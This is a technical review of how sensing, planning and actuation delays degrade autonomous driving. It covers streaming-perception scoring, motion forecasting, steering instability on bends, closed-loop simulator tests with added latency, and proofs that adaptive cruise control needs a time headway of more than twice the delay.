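One demonstration can't show how often this happens. Pham and colleagues report similar outcomes in other scenarios they tried, but describe only this one in detail. Adding four vehicles also both slowed detection and made the lane change harder, and the demonstration doesn't separate these effects. A clearer test would keep the original traffic and delay the detections artificially, or keep the extra vehicles and run the detector on a faster computer. If the car still froze in the second test, latency would not be the main cause.

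### A lead vehicle missing for 0.4 seconds

A gap in detections can be dangerous well before a track reaches Autoware's one-second limit. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulated highway driving in which the vehicle ahead temporarily disappeared from perception. When that vehicle was missing for more than 0.4 seconds, the ego vehicle began braking an average of 0.6 seconds later than normal, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision, compared with none under normal perception. The lowest time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds.

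The extra delay arose because the emergency braking controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared and restarted its danger assessment. A tracker that kept predicting the vehicle's position through the gap could have avoided this restart, so the collision rate reflects this system's design as much as the effect of a 0.4-second gap in general.

When detections came and went from frame to frame, the car alternated between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs. Requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking reduced false braking by 63.7%. At ten frames a second, however, this rule delays braking for a real obstacle by at least 200 ms. Slowing down whenever perception became unstable cut the highway collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4% but lengthened journeys by 6.8%.

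These percentages come from an unnamed simulator and two simple controllers. Ganiuly and colleagues set the emergency brake to act when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds, yet they report emergency braking in normal runs whose time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds. Errors in the perceived distance could explain this discrepancy, but they don't discuss it.

### Scoring a detector when its output arrives

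Ordinary benchmarks compare a detector's output with the frame it processed, regardless of how long the processing took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed comparing the output with the world at the moment of use. At each moment t, its benchmark compares the latest output finished before t with where the objects are at t. A detector therefore loses points if its boxes are out of date, even if they were accurate for the frame it processed, and speed does not make up for inaccurate boxes.

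The test used city driving videos at 30 frames a second and a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017. The scores are average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on finding the right objects and drawing accurate boxes around them.

| Setup | Inference time (ms) | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, ordinary scoring | 701 | 38.0 |
| The same detector, streaming | 701 | 6.2 |
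| Fast detector with small images, streaming | 31 | 6.0 |
| Medium-speed detector, streaming | 57 | 12.0 |
| With better choice of frames | 57 | 13.0 |
| With Kalman forecasts as well | 57 | 16.7 |
| With larger images as well | 93 | 17.8 |

The best detector was neither the most accurate nor the fastest. Forecasting where objects would be when the result came out changed which settings worked best, making a more accurate detection that took 93 ms worthwhile. Simulating unlimited GPUs raised the score only to 20.3, little more than half of the ordinary score.

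A better choice of frames sometimes means leaving the GPU idle. Suppose inference takes one and a half frame intervals. When the detector finishes its first frame, the newest available frame is already half an interval old. If the detector starts on it at once, the result will be two intervals old when it comes out. Waiting half an interval for a fresh frame delays the next result, but that result will be only one and a half intervals old when it comes out.

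The same position error lowers AP more for small objects than for large ones. If a pedestrian's box is half a metre wide and the pedestrian has moved 0.25 m sideways, the old and new boxes share a third of their combined area, and the benchmark counts the detection as a miss. For a car 4.5 m long that has moved the same distance forward, the boxes share 89%. AP also doesn't measure speed, so the 1.8 m/s error in the braking example doesn't lower it.

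The 2020 benchmark scored boxes in 2D camera images, where everything shifts when the camera moves. Peng and colleagues built a 3D version, in which software can correct for the ego vehicle's motion. On a Jetson AGX Orin, their network produced only about two results a second. They compared several ways of filling the time between results, including a small network that predicts each object's path and uses that path to estimate the object's position after the actual delay.

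In *Bend the Clock*, Sen, Cottereau and colleagues (2026) tested a much shorter delay of 33 ms with event cameras, which report brightness changes at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. They trained a detector to predict where objects will be 33 ms after its latest input. The scores in the table come from different datasets and measures, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Old positions | Constant speed | Kalman filter | Learned forecast |
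|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, driving | 30.4 | 33.1 | – | 35.3 |
| Sen and colleagues, driving | 43.2 | 44.7 | 45.6 | 46.2 |
| Sen and colleagues, drones | 26.9 | 39.8 | 40.0 | 45.0 |

Simple forecasts recover much of the performance lost to delay. In Peng and colleagues' test, speeding up the network from about 2 to 3.4 results a second raised the score to 33.4, and assuming constant speed raised it almost as much. Their learned forecast did better than both, but the full system still scored only about 80% of what it did under ordinary scoring. In Sen and colleagues' driving test, the score without delay was 47.4, so the learned forecast recovered 72% of the loss and the Kalman filter 56%.

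Delay affects some objects much more than others, and an average score doesn't show this. Sen and colleagues divided the objects in the driving data into three equal groups by how far they moved across the image relative to their size. The 33 ms delay lowered the score by 0.5 points for the slowest group, 2.2 for the middle one and 10.1 for the fastest. Even a long delay may therefore barely lower the average in a dataset full of parked cars.

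### When forecasting stops compensating

The formulas show how much delay a constant-speed forecast can tolerate. If the planner can accept a position error of e and a speed error of s, the latency must stay below both of these limits:

L = √(2e/a) and L = s/a

If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², a position tolerance of 0.5 m allows a delay of 410 ms, but a speed tolerance of 1 m/s allows only 170 ms. A system can therefore estimate the car's position accurately enough and still get its speed badly wrong.

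A forecast can include acceleration to account for braking. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) describes a roadside camera that warns pedestrians about approaching cyclists, and tests forecasts with and without an acceleration term for camera delays of up to 500 ms. However, acceleration is hard to measure from positions. If each position has a random error of about 0.1 m and frames are 100 ms apart, an acceleration calculated from three frames has a typical error of 24 m/s², several times the hardest braking of an ordinary car. Over 0.3 seconds, that error would misplace the car by 1.1 m, four times the error from ignoring its braking. Averaging over more frames reduces the noise but makes the estimate slower to register new braking.

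Turns are also difficult for learned forecasts. *DATA* (2025) studies vehicles that share their detections by radio, which adds transmission delay. In turning scenes with delays of 300 and 500 ms, the misalignment reached a full vehicle length. An earlier method, FFNet, corrected the movement of the main traffic flow but not the sideways movement of turning cars. The new method corrected both in the examples shown.

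Much of the accuracy loss can occur early in the delay. In another study of shared perception, *Fresh, Not Full* (2026), eight frames of delay lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, and the first frame alone accounted for 3.8 of them. One likely reason is that the score counts a detection only if its box closely overlaps the car's true position. Once a moving car's box falls below the required overlap, further delay can't lower the score for that detection. In the same study, accuracy was 5.4 points higher with a smaller message that arrived on time than with a larger one that arrived a frame late.

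A learned forecast also depends on the speeds in its training data. Sen and colleagues trained their network on recordings of drones at normal speed, then tested it on sped-up recordings. Its score fell from 44.9 to 23.5 at double speed and to 5.6 at quadruple speed. Training on a mixture of speeds raised the quadruple-speed score to 23.2. The network also predicts a fixed 33 ms ahead, so if a busy GPU takes 60 ms, its forecast is 27 ms short. Peng and colleagues' method avoids this by predicting a whole path and choosing the point on it once the actual latency is known.

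Some changes in motion can't be detected in the data before they happen. In one of the roadside camera's simulated scenarios, a cyclist rides straight and then swerves towards a pedestrian at close range. Even with no camera delay, the alert came only when the cyclist was closest to the pedestrian. Delay makes such cases worse because the system still forecasts a straight path until it receives frames showing the swerve.

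## How stale perception degrades planning and driving

Forecasting removes only part of the error in late detections, and the rest reaches the planner. Planning also takes time, so a trajectory can be outdated by the time it is ready, even if its inputs were perfect.

### How a planner fails on old input

A trajectory starts from the ego vehicle's position, heading and speed at the moment planning begins. If the vehicle is braking at 3 m/s² and planning and message passing take 100 ms, the vehicle is 0.3 m/s slower than the trajectory's first point by the time the controller receives it. If the controller takes that point as its current target, it eases off the brake to regain speed. The next trajectory has the same effect, so the vehicle brakes more gently than any of the trajectories required. A controller can avoid this by using timestamps to skip the part of the trajectory that has already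 passed.

An end-to-end network that outputs steering and pedal commands doesn't provide a list of future points, so the controller can't compensate for delay by skipping to a later one. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun approximate the resulting mismatch between the vehicle's sensed and actual states as vL in position and ωL in heading, where v is the speed, L is the delay and ω is the yaw rate, or rate of turn. At 10 m/s on a bend with a radius of 50 m, ω is 0.2 radians per second. With a delay of 150 ms, the command is therefore meant for a position about 1.5 m behind the vehicle and a heading about 1.7 degrees from its current one.

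Delay can also make a closing gap in traffic look large enough to turn through when it isn't. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. The turn takes 4 seconds, and the planner requires the other car to arrive at least 0.5 seconds after the turn ends. In the latest frame, that car is 70 m away and travelling at 15 m/s, so it would arrive in 4.67 seconds and leave a margin of 0.67 seconds. If the frame is 300 ms old, the car is now 65.5 m away and the margin is only 0.37 seconds, so the planner starts a turn that violates its own requirement. Extrapolating the car's position at constant speed corrects the error, unless its driver has accelerated since the frame was captured.

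*LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists eight driving questions whose right answer can change during a delay, including whether to merge in front of another car, pass a parked truck or enter a junction before a pedestrian reaches the crossing. The paper concerns vehicles that ask a remote human operator for help, which usually takes much longer than perception. In simulation, showing the operator how the collision risk would grow during the delay cut the collision rate by a factor of up to nine.

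When a new frame contradicts the previous one, the planner may have to abandon a manoeuvre the vehicle has already begun. For example, the vehicle may start to change lanes because an old frame shows a free lane, and then the next result shows a car there. The vehicle has to return from between two lanes, with less room than if it had waited. Longer intervals between results make these contradictions larger. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves 0.15 m in 100 ms but 0.6 m in 400 ms, which can be enough to move from the kerb into the vehicle's path. Constant replanning can even leave a car stationary, as in the lane-change simulation by Pham and colleagues.

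### A late steering command on a bend

In *PLM-Net*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) explain how delay affects steering using two cars, one that steers by the current camera image and one that steers by an older image. On a straight road, both keep the wheel centred, so the delay makes no difference. When the bend begins, the first car turns, but the second car's image still shows the straight, so it keeps going straight. By the time it turns, it is off-centre and pointing the wrong way, and each later correction also arrives late. The second car zigzags even after the road straightens.

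The first error is easy to calculate. If the car drives straight for a distance vL after entering a bend of radius R, then:

lateral error ≈ (vL)² / 2R

heading error ≈ vL / R

The table applies these formulas to a car travelling at 10 m/s on a bend with a radius of 50 m.

| Delay (ms) | Distance driven straight (m) | Lateral error (m) | Heading error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
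| 200 | 2 | 0.04 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.25 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.00 | 11.5 |

A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m of space on each side, so only the one-second delay is enough by itself to take it out of the lane. Holding each command until the next one arrives makes the error worse. If the system makes one decision every 500 ms and each takes 500 ms to compute, the bend can begin just after the camera captures a frame. The car then drives straight for a full second and ends up 1 m off-centre.

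Cars can nevertheless leave the road with much shorter delays, because steering is a feedback loop. Pure pursuit, a common steering rule, aims the car at a point on the path a distance d ahead. For small errors on a straight road, and with steering that responds instantly, the car's lateral error y follows this equation:

y″(t) = −(2v/d) y′(t − L) − (2v²/d²) y(t − L)

The last term turns the car back towards the path, and the term with y′ slows its approach so that it doesn't shoot past. Without delay, the car settles with hardly any overshoot. With delay, both terms respond to where the car was L seconds ago, so the car goes on steering left after it has already returned to the path. Solving for the point at which the swings stop shrinking gives a limit of about:

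L = 0.52 d / v

When a car steers toward a point ahead on its path, perception delay can make it swing from side to side. The swings die out only if the delay is less than roughly half the time the car needs to reach that point. At 30 km/h with the point 4 m ahead, the limit is about 250 ms. Beyond the limit each swing is larger than the last, so a small increase in delay can turn a wobble into a crash. Aiming further ahead raises the limit but makes the car cut corners. The limit is lower in a real car because its steering also takes time to respond.

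### Driving tests with added delay

Only a closed-loop test, in which the system's commands move the vehicle and so change what it senses next, can reveal this kind of instability. But an ordinary closed-loop simulation can still hide the effect of delay. In synchronous mode, the CARLA simulator can pause traffic until the driving software responds, so even a very slow network delivers its command on time. Researchers therefore have to add the delay themselves. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) uses a typical method. If inference takes longer than one simulation step, the car skips decisions and keeps its previous steering, throttle and brake settings.

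Weng and Yun used CARLA to test a network that drives from a single camera. They ran two routes in each of two towns with no traffic, light traffic and heavier traffic, which gave 12 runs per setting. They tested four versions of the network, which differed in training and image size. With up to 100 ms of added delay, each version completed 92–100% of its runs and collided in 0–25% of them. At 200 ms, each version completed at most one of its 12 runs (0–8%) and collided in 83–100% of them.

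In these tests, driving performance dropped sharply at a perception delay of about 150 ms. At that delay, a full-resolution network completed 11 of its 12 runs but collided in seven. It crossed lane markings an average of 66.5 times per route, up from 9.8 at 100 ms, so lane keeping deteriorated before the completion rate fell.

Wang and colleagues tested SWIFT, their system with a slow and a fast network, on a much larger set of routes, the 220 in the CARLA benchmark Bench2Drive. They ran every route three times at each delay. Bench2Drive's driving score, from 0 to 100, combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

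| Added delay (ms) | Driving score | Successful runs out of 660 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.3 | 372 | 56.4% |
| 100 | 75.6 | 344 | 52.1% |
| 500 | 50.2 | 110 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 6 | 0.9% |

The 100 ms row is the most realistic for SWIFT, whose fast network takes about 110 ms per decision. The last row approximates a design that waits 942 ms for the slow network before every decision.

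A third experiment concerns teleoperation, in which a driver or computer elsewhere controls the vehicle over a network. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) used a program as the remote driver, which detected the lane markings and steered by pure pursuit. It drove a simulated car at 30 km/h, with no other traffic, on three routes with bends and on the hardest part of each, with 30 runs per setting. The Wi-Fi link and video encoding delayed the images by about 62 ms even with no added delay.

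| Added image delay (ms) | Added command delay (ms) | Median measured image delay (ms) | Runs completed | Lateral error, 95th percentile (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 62 | 100% | 2.3 |
| 75 | 0 | 136 | 93% | 2.7 |
| 150 | 0 | 211 | 50% | 3.9 |
| 225 | 0 | 287 | 37% | 9.3 |
| 150 | 75 | 211 | 30% | 4.6 |
| 225 | 100 | 287 | 10% | 13.2 |

Khalil and Kwon conclude that completion falls below 50% between 150 and 225 ms, but the largest drop in their results comes earlier, between 75 and 150 ms of added delay. In the tests in the fourth and fifth rows, the added delay totaled 225 ms, and the car completed 11 of 30 runs in the fourth and 9 of 30 in the fifth. It therefore made little difference whether the delay affected the images or the commands.

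The lateral errors in these two rows, 9.3 and 4.6 m, include only completed runs. Excluding runs that ended in a crash can make a worse setting look better. Even without added delay, the error is 2.3 m, more than half the width of a normal lane, although the car rarely crossed a lane marking in those runs. The changes between settings are therefore more informative than the absolute values.

Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, tested delay on a much slower vehicle, a simulated copy of their miniature car, by feeding it old camera frames. The car stayed on all four routes at every delay tested, including 300 ms. Its average lateral error without delay was 2.2 cm. On the most sensitive route, which has two turns in a row, the error grew from 2.5 cm to 11–12 cm once the delay exceeded 150 ms, because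 the second turn began before the car had recovered from its late response to the first.

Evidence from full-size vehicles is scarcer. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* reports a trial in which researchers measured the delay from camera frame to finished plan on the vehicle's own computer. The two models with the highest benchmark scores exceeded the delay limit, and neither completed a trip when it controlled the vehicle. The best-scoring model that met the limit passed four of its five trips. The models also differed in other ways, so the trial doesn't prove that delay caused the failures. In the same paper's simulations, one leading model collided on 80–90% of routes when the time allowed for each decision was shorter than the model's inference time.

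### Why the limits differ

The table compares the delays at which fewer than half the runs succeeded. It includes the lane-keeping network that Khalil and Kwon used in PLM-Net. That network left the test track once the delay exceeded 300–350 ms.

| Test | Driving task | Added delay at which most runs failed | Time between decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and Yun | Two towns, with and without traffic | 200 ms | Grew with the delay |
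| Wang and colleagues, SWIFT | 220 varied routes | 500 ms | Grew with the delay above 100 ms |
| Khalil and Kwon, teleoperation | Bends at 30 km/h, no traffic | 150–225 ms | Unchanged |
| Khalil and Kwon, PLM-Net | Test track at 60 km/h, no traffic | 300–350 ms | Unchanged |
| Couto and colleagues | Miniature town, no traffic | None up to 300 ms | Unchanged |

The miniature car tolerates delay because it moves slowly. It drives autonomously at 0.15 m/s, so it travels 4.5 cm in 300 ms. An ordinary car's wheelbase is about 12 times as long, which makes the equivalent distance about half a metre. The teleoperated car travelled 1.8 m during the 211 ms image delay at which half of its runs failed.

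Speed alone doesn't explain the PLM-Net result. The PLM-Net car drove twice as fast as the teleoperated one and travelled at least 5 m during the delay that took it off the track. The routes and steering methods also differed. The teleoperation routes included 90-degree turns, where a late command puts the car at the wrong angle almost immediately, and the PLM-Net track may have had gentler bends.

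The measured delay limit also depends on how a study defines failure. In the teleoperation study, a collision ended the run. Weng and Yun counted a run as complete if the car recovered and reached its destination. Under the stricter rule, their full-resolution network would have completed at most 5 of 12 runs at 150 ms, so its limit would appear to be 150 ms instead of 200. SWIFT failed on 44% of runs with no added delay, because many Bench2Drive routes contain situations it can't handle. Wang and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 500 ms, so their results don't show whether SWIFT's success rate fell gradually or suddenly.

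The first two experiments also can't separate the effect of late decisions from that of infrequent ones, because the time between decisions grew with the delay in both. At delays of 100 ms or more, Weng and Yun set the interval equal to the delay, and Wang and colleagues let SWIFT start its next decision only when the previous command had taken effect. As the first section showed, such a system uses data between L and 2L old. With a nominal delay of 200 ms, the data behind each of Weng and Yun's commands was 200 ms old when the command took effect and 400 ms old when the next one replaced it. If the network had continued to issue 20 commands a second, the data would have been at most 250 ms old.

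SWIFT's first 100 ms of delay is an exception because it did not lengthen the interval between decisions. SWIFT normally makes ten decisions a second, so the interval was 100 ms in the first two rows of its table. Latency alone therefore lowered the driving score from 80.3 to 75.6. The teleoperation study also changed only the latency, because the network delayed each video frame without reducing the number that arrived. Its results show that latency alone can make steering unstable.

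### Fast control on an old route

In *Beyond Planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite test, keeping latency at 100 ms and reducing the number of perception results per second. Their driving system, DIVA, turns camera and LiDAR data into a route and a target speed. A separate fast path calculates steering, throttle and brake commands 20 times a second, whether or not a new perception result has arrived.

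Between perception results, the fast path measures how far the car has moved and turned since the last sensor frame. It shifts and rotates the stored route by that amount, so the route stays fixed to the road as the car moves. A small network then calculates new commands from the route and the car's current speed and yaw rate. This cycle takes 3.8 ms on a desktop computer, compared with 18.6 ms for a cycle that includes perception.

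On 52 difficult Bench2Drive routes, slower perception barely changed DIVA's driving score, and the car strayed only slightly further from the lane centre. When the researchers switched off the fast path and held each command until the next perception result, the same network's score fell sharply at five perception results a second. They also replaced the small network with a conventional controller that followed the shifted route. Its score also stayed close to normal, so most of the tolerance seems to come from updating the route and using fresh measurements.

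At five results a second with 100 ms of latency, the perception data were between 100 and 300 ms old with or without the fast path, so their age can't explain why only one version failed. The difference was that the fast path could correct the car's own position and speed every 50 ms. The sharp drop in performance that Weng and Yun found at about 150 ms may likewise be due more to holding commands than to the age of the perception data.

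*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* gives a theoretical reason. Holding the last command uses no new measurements of the car's own motion, so the error keeps growing. Following the last plan with fresh measurements adds an error at most proportional to how much the plan would have changed during the delay, provided the controller reliably brings the car back to its planned path. On a bend, the planned route hardly changes in 300 ms because the road doesn't move, but it changes completely if a pedestrian steps out.

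The fast path can't help with the pedestrian, because it receives no new information about other road users between perception results. With five results a second and 100 ms of latency, up to 300 ms can pass before the route or target speed reflects the pedestrian. Only four of the 52 routes focus on emergency braking, so the steady overall score is weak evidence about such cases. The test also took place in simulation and used a single, fairly short latency.

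SWIFT deals with this problem by giving its fast network current camera images as well as the slow network's forecast. When Wang and colleagues blocked the current images, SWIFT's Bench2Drive score fell by 10.8 points. Its success rate fell from 88% to 62% in emergency braking scenarios and from 60% to 40% in scenarios where it had to give way.

When SWIFT has current images, its slow network's forecast can be quite old without lowering the score much. On recorded scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, the score stayed between 90.7 and 90.9 for forecasts up to 1.5 seconds old and fell to 89.4 at 2 seconds. The slow network learns to predict 2 seconds ahead, which just covers the one second between updates plus the 0.94 seconds each update takes on Bench2Drive. When the network was trained to predict only one second ahead, the score fell by 0.8 points with forecasts 1 second old and by 1.7 points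 with forecasts 1.5 seconds old.

*ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes another division of this kind, in which the large driving model runs only when needed and feedback control continues with current observations in between. In simulated drives, the system skipped the model on about 71% of steps. This reduced the mean decision time for the driving model SimLingo from 539 to 281 ms. For AutoMoT, the median fell from 171 to 107 ms, but the mean rose from 139 to 155 ms because the occasional updates took so long. A vehicle with such a system still needs a safe response to events during an update.

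### Predicting where the vehicle will be

A planner can compensate for its own delay by starting the trajectory where the vehicle will be when the trajectory takes effect. In the braking example in the first section, the planner started processing the new data at 160 ms and the vehicle began to slow down at 260 ms. At 25 m/s, the trajectory should therefore start 2.5 m ahead of the position measured at 160 ms.

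To find that starting point, the software takes the vehicle's latest measured state and predicts the effect of the commands it has already sent. If the speed and yaw rate stay constant, it shifts the estimated position forward by vL and turns the heading by ωL. If the vehicle is already braking, the software also has to subtract the speed the vehicle will lose. This method needs accurate delay estimates and a good vehicle model. When Wang, Li and colleagues added an unexpected delay between DIVA's commands and the actuators, DIVA remained stable, but a conventional controller that corrected for estimated steering and acceleration errors became much less accurate.

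PLM-Net applies prediction to the steering command itself. It leaves an existing lane-keeping network unchanged and adds a second network that predicts what the steering angle should be 150, 200, 250, 300 and 350 ms after the image. The system measures the current delay and interpolates between the two nearest predictions. For a delay of 180 ms, it adds 40% of the 150 ms prediction to 60% of the 200 ms prediction. To train the second network, Khalil and Kwon paired each image from a recording of human driving with the steering angles the driver used shortly afterwards.

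The PLM-Net paper tested its model in simulation at about 60 km/h and compared the model's steering with that of the original network without delay. The table converts the reported errors into degrees of steering-wheel rotation.

| Delay | Average error of the original network (degrees) | Average error with PLM-Net (degrees) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 200 ms | 86 | 33 | 62% |
| Varying from 0 to 350 ms | 150 | 32 | 79% |

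The remaining error was about the same for both kinds of delay, so jitter did little harm as long as the system knew the current delay. The second network added only 3.6 ms of computing time. Most measures of the car's path over the full track also improved, but the total area between its path and the lane centre did not. With a constant delay of 200 ms, that area was about 70% larger with PLM-Net than with the delayed original network, even though the steering was closer to normal.

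The test had one car on one track at a fixed speed, with no traffic, and the simulator supplied the exact delay. A real vehicle would have to calculate the delay from timestamps, which can introduce the errors described earlier. The method also relies on the camera image showing the road that the car will reach during the delay. The image usually shows an upcoming bend, but it can't show that a car further ahead is about to brake. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that a network can learn to anticipate predictable changes during a delay, but more training data can't provide information that arrives only later.

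### Switching resolution near traffic lights

Shortening the delay is another option, but a faster network may miss small objects. Weng and Yun trained one network to accept either full-size images or images reduced to 75% of their width and height, which contain 56% as many pixels. The network uses the same main weights for both sizes, so the computer doesn't have to store two complete networks. At the same delay, the smaller images led to clearly more red-light violations than the full-size images but about as many lane crossings, because traffic lights take up few pixels and lane markings are easier to see.

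They therefore used small images by default, switched to full-size ones within 5 m of a traffic light, and switched back once the vehicle was more than 15 m away. The table shows the results of 12 runs for each setup, with simulated delays for each image size.

| Image size | Delay (ms) | Runs with a collision | Lane crossings per route | Red-light violations, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 17% | 6.7 | 42 |
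| Switching | 50 or 100 | 0% | 5.5 | 15 |
| Full | 100 | 8% | 9.8 | 14 |
| Small | 100 | 25% | 11.3 | 43 |
| Switching | 100 or 150 | 0% | 10.8 | 17 |
| Full | 150 | 58% | 66.5 | 18 |

Switching between image sizes led to almost as few red-light violations as using full-size images and no more lane crossings than using small ones. In the slower setup, the network tolerated the 150 ms delay near traffic lights, although a constant 150 ms delay had ruined its lane keeping. The differences in collisions are less certain, since a rate of 17% is two runs out of 12. The number of lane crossings also varied so much between runs that the small improvement over the low-resolution network may be due to chance.

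The switch also relied on what Weng and Yun call an oracle, in which the simulator gave the network the exact distance to each traffic light. They suggest that a real vehicle could use a map instead, though this would require an accurate position and the map wouldn't include temporary lights. A real vehicle would also have to switch earlier. At 30 km/h and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs almost 6 m to stop, plus 0.8 m for a delay of 100 ms, so it can't wait until it is 5 m from the light for a clear image.

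## How delay limits speed and gap control

Delay affects speed and gap control much as it affects steering, because corrections arrive late and overshoot. In traffic, the overshoot also spreads, since each following driver or computer reacts to the vehicle in front. A harmless swing in one car's speed can grow into hard braking several cars back.

### The constant-headway controller

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) maintains a gap between a car and the vehicle ahead. Most systems hold a constant time headway, which is the gap divided by the car's speed. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) explains that researchers ruled out the simpler option of keeping a constant distance in the mid-1990s because it lacks basic stability.

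The desired gap is:

desired gap = d + hv

Here d is the distance to keep at a standstill, h is the time headway and v is the ego vehicle's speed. The gap error is the actual gap minus the desired gap, and the speed difference is the speed of the vehicle ahead minus v. The controller combines them into a commanded acceleration, u:

u = k_p × gap error + k_v × speed difference

The gains k_p and k_v set how strongly the controller reacts to the gap error and the speed difference. Suppose d is 5 m, h is 1.2 seconds, k_p is 0.1 and k_v is 0.8. At 25 m/s, the desired gap is 5 + 1.2 × 25 = 35 m. If the actual gap is 33 m and the vehicle ahead is 1 m/s slower, the controller commands 0.1 × (−2) + 0.8 × (−1) = −1 m/s², which is gentle braking.

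### Why late corrections overshoot

Suppose the ego vehicle's speed oscillates around the speed of the vehicle ahead at 1 radian per second, so each cycle takes 6.3 seconds. A delay of 0.3 seconds is about a twentieth of a cycle, which is a phase loss of 17 degrees out of 360. At twice the frequency, the same delay causes a phase loss of 34 degrees.

Without delay, the part of the command that responds to the speed difference falls to zero when the ego vehicle matches the other vehicle's speed. If delay causes a phase loss of 17 degrees, that part is still at about 30% of its peak at that moment, because the sine of 17 degrees is about 0.3. The ego vehicle therefore keeps braking after it has slowed enough and drops below the other vehicle's speed. It later accelerates for too long for the same reason.

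A single car can tolerate a long delay before its swings stop dying out. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2020) derive this limit in *V2I-Based Platooning Design with Delay Awareness*, and with the gains above it is about 1.6 seconds. A line of cars tolerates much less delay, because swings that die out in each car can still grow from one car to the next.

### Headway of more than twice the delay

A line of vehicles is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes back from vehicle to vehicle. *Parasitic Actuation Lag Limits the Minimum Employable Time Headway* (Ma, Pagilla and Darbha, 2025) proves that engineers can make adaptive cruise control (ACC) string stable if the time headway is more than twice the largest possible delay.

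The proof starts with the factor G by which a gap error grows from one vehicle to the next. If the error swings at a frequency ω and each vehicle carries out its commands after a delay L, then:

G² = (k_v²ω² + k_p²) / (ω⁴ − 2γω³ sin(ωL) + γ²ω² − 2k_pω² cos(ωL) + k_p²)

Here γ = k_v + hk_p, which is how strongly the controller reacts to the ego vehicle's own speed. String stability requires G to be at most 1 at every frequency. That is the case if:

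ω² − 2γω sin(ωL) + γ² − 2k_p cos(ωL) − k_v² ≥ 0

To remove the sine and cosine, Ma and colleagues use the facts that sin(ωL) is never greater than ωL and cos(ωL) is never greater than 1. The requirement is therefore met whenever:

(1 − 2γL)ω² + γ² − 2k_p − k_v² ≥ 0

This holds at every frequency if neither the factor in front of ω² nor the rest of the expression is negative. Written in terms of the gains, these two conditions are:

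k_v + hk_p ≤ 1/(2L)

k_v + ½hk_p ≥ 1/h

The first condition stops the controller from reacting too strongly for its delay. The second makes it react strongly enough to keep gap errors from growing. Since k_v + hk_p is larger than k_v + ½hk_p, both conditions can hold only if 1/h is less than 1/(2L), so h must be greater than 2L. When h is greater than 2L, a small k_p and a suitable k_v satisfy both.

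For a delay of 0.5 seconds, the headway must therefore exceed 1 second. Each further 100 ms of delay adds 0.2 seconds to the required headway, or 5 m at 25 m/s. Ma and colleagues simulated ten vehicles following a leader at 25 m/s with a delay of 0.5 seconds. The gap errors shrank along the line with a headway of 1.2 seconds and the gains used above, but grew with a headway of 0.9 seconds. If the gains stay the same, the formula for G gives a growth of about 2% per vehicle for the 20-second wave in the simulation, which compounds to about 27% over ten vehicles.

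Radio links between vehicles reduce the necessary headway. The table applies the paper's formulas to a delay of 0.5 seconds. The formulas assume that radio messages arrive instantly.

| Information the follower uses | Minimum headway (s) | Distance at 25 m/s, without the standstill gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap and speed of the vehicle ahead | 1.00 | 25.0 |
| Its acceleration as well, with a gain of 0.5 | 0.67 | 16.7 |
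| Position, speed and acceleration of three vehicles ahead, with an acceleration gain of 0.2 | 0.31 | 7.8 |

The proof shows that a headway above 2L is enough for string stability. It doesn't show that every shorter headway fails, because it replaces the sine and cosine with larger values. *Analysis and experimental validation of decentralized controllers for delayed spacing policies* (2025) proves that a different controller, which follows a delayed version of the desired gap, is string stable if and only if the headway is at least twice the delay.

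The theorem by Ma and colleagues also treats the delay as unknown but constant, so it does not cover jitter.

### When late sensing has the same effect

In the theorem, the measurements are current and the vehicle carries out the command late. Late measurements have exactly the same effect if all of them are equally late. In both cases, the acceleration at time t is:

a(t) = k_p × gap error(t − L) + k_v × speed difference(t − L)

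This equation is the same whether the delay occurs before or after the controller calculates the command. In the system that Wang and colleagues propose, for example, every vehicle sends its position and speed to a roadside computer, which calculates all the commands from equally old data.

Sensing and actuation delays add up. In the Sony Honda computer, the planner's output came an average of 296 ms after the camera exposure. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) puts the powertrain delay of passenger cars at about 0.5 to 1 second. With the lower figure, the total delay is about 0.8 seconds, so the headway must exceed 1.6 seconds, or 40 m at 25 m/s.

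Usually, though, the measurements are not equally late. A car measures its own speed almost instantly, while data on the vehicle ahead take longer to process. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, use a model of this kind. In it, the gap and the speed of the vehicle ahead are L seconds old, but the ego vehicle's speed is current. The same steps as in the proof above then lead to a different condition for string stability:

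2hk_v + h²k_p ≥ 2 + 2L(k_v + hk_p)

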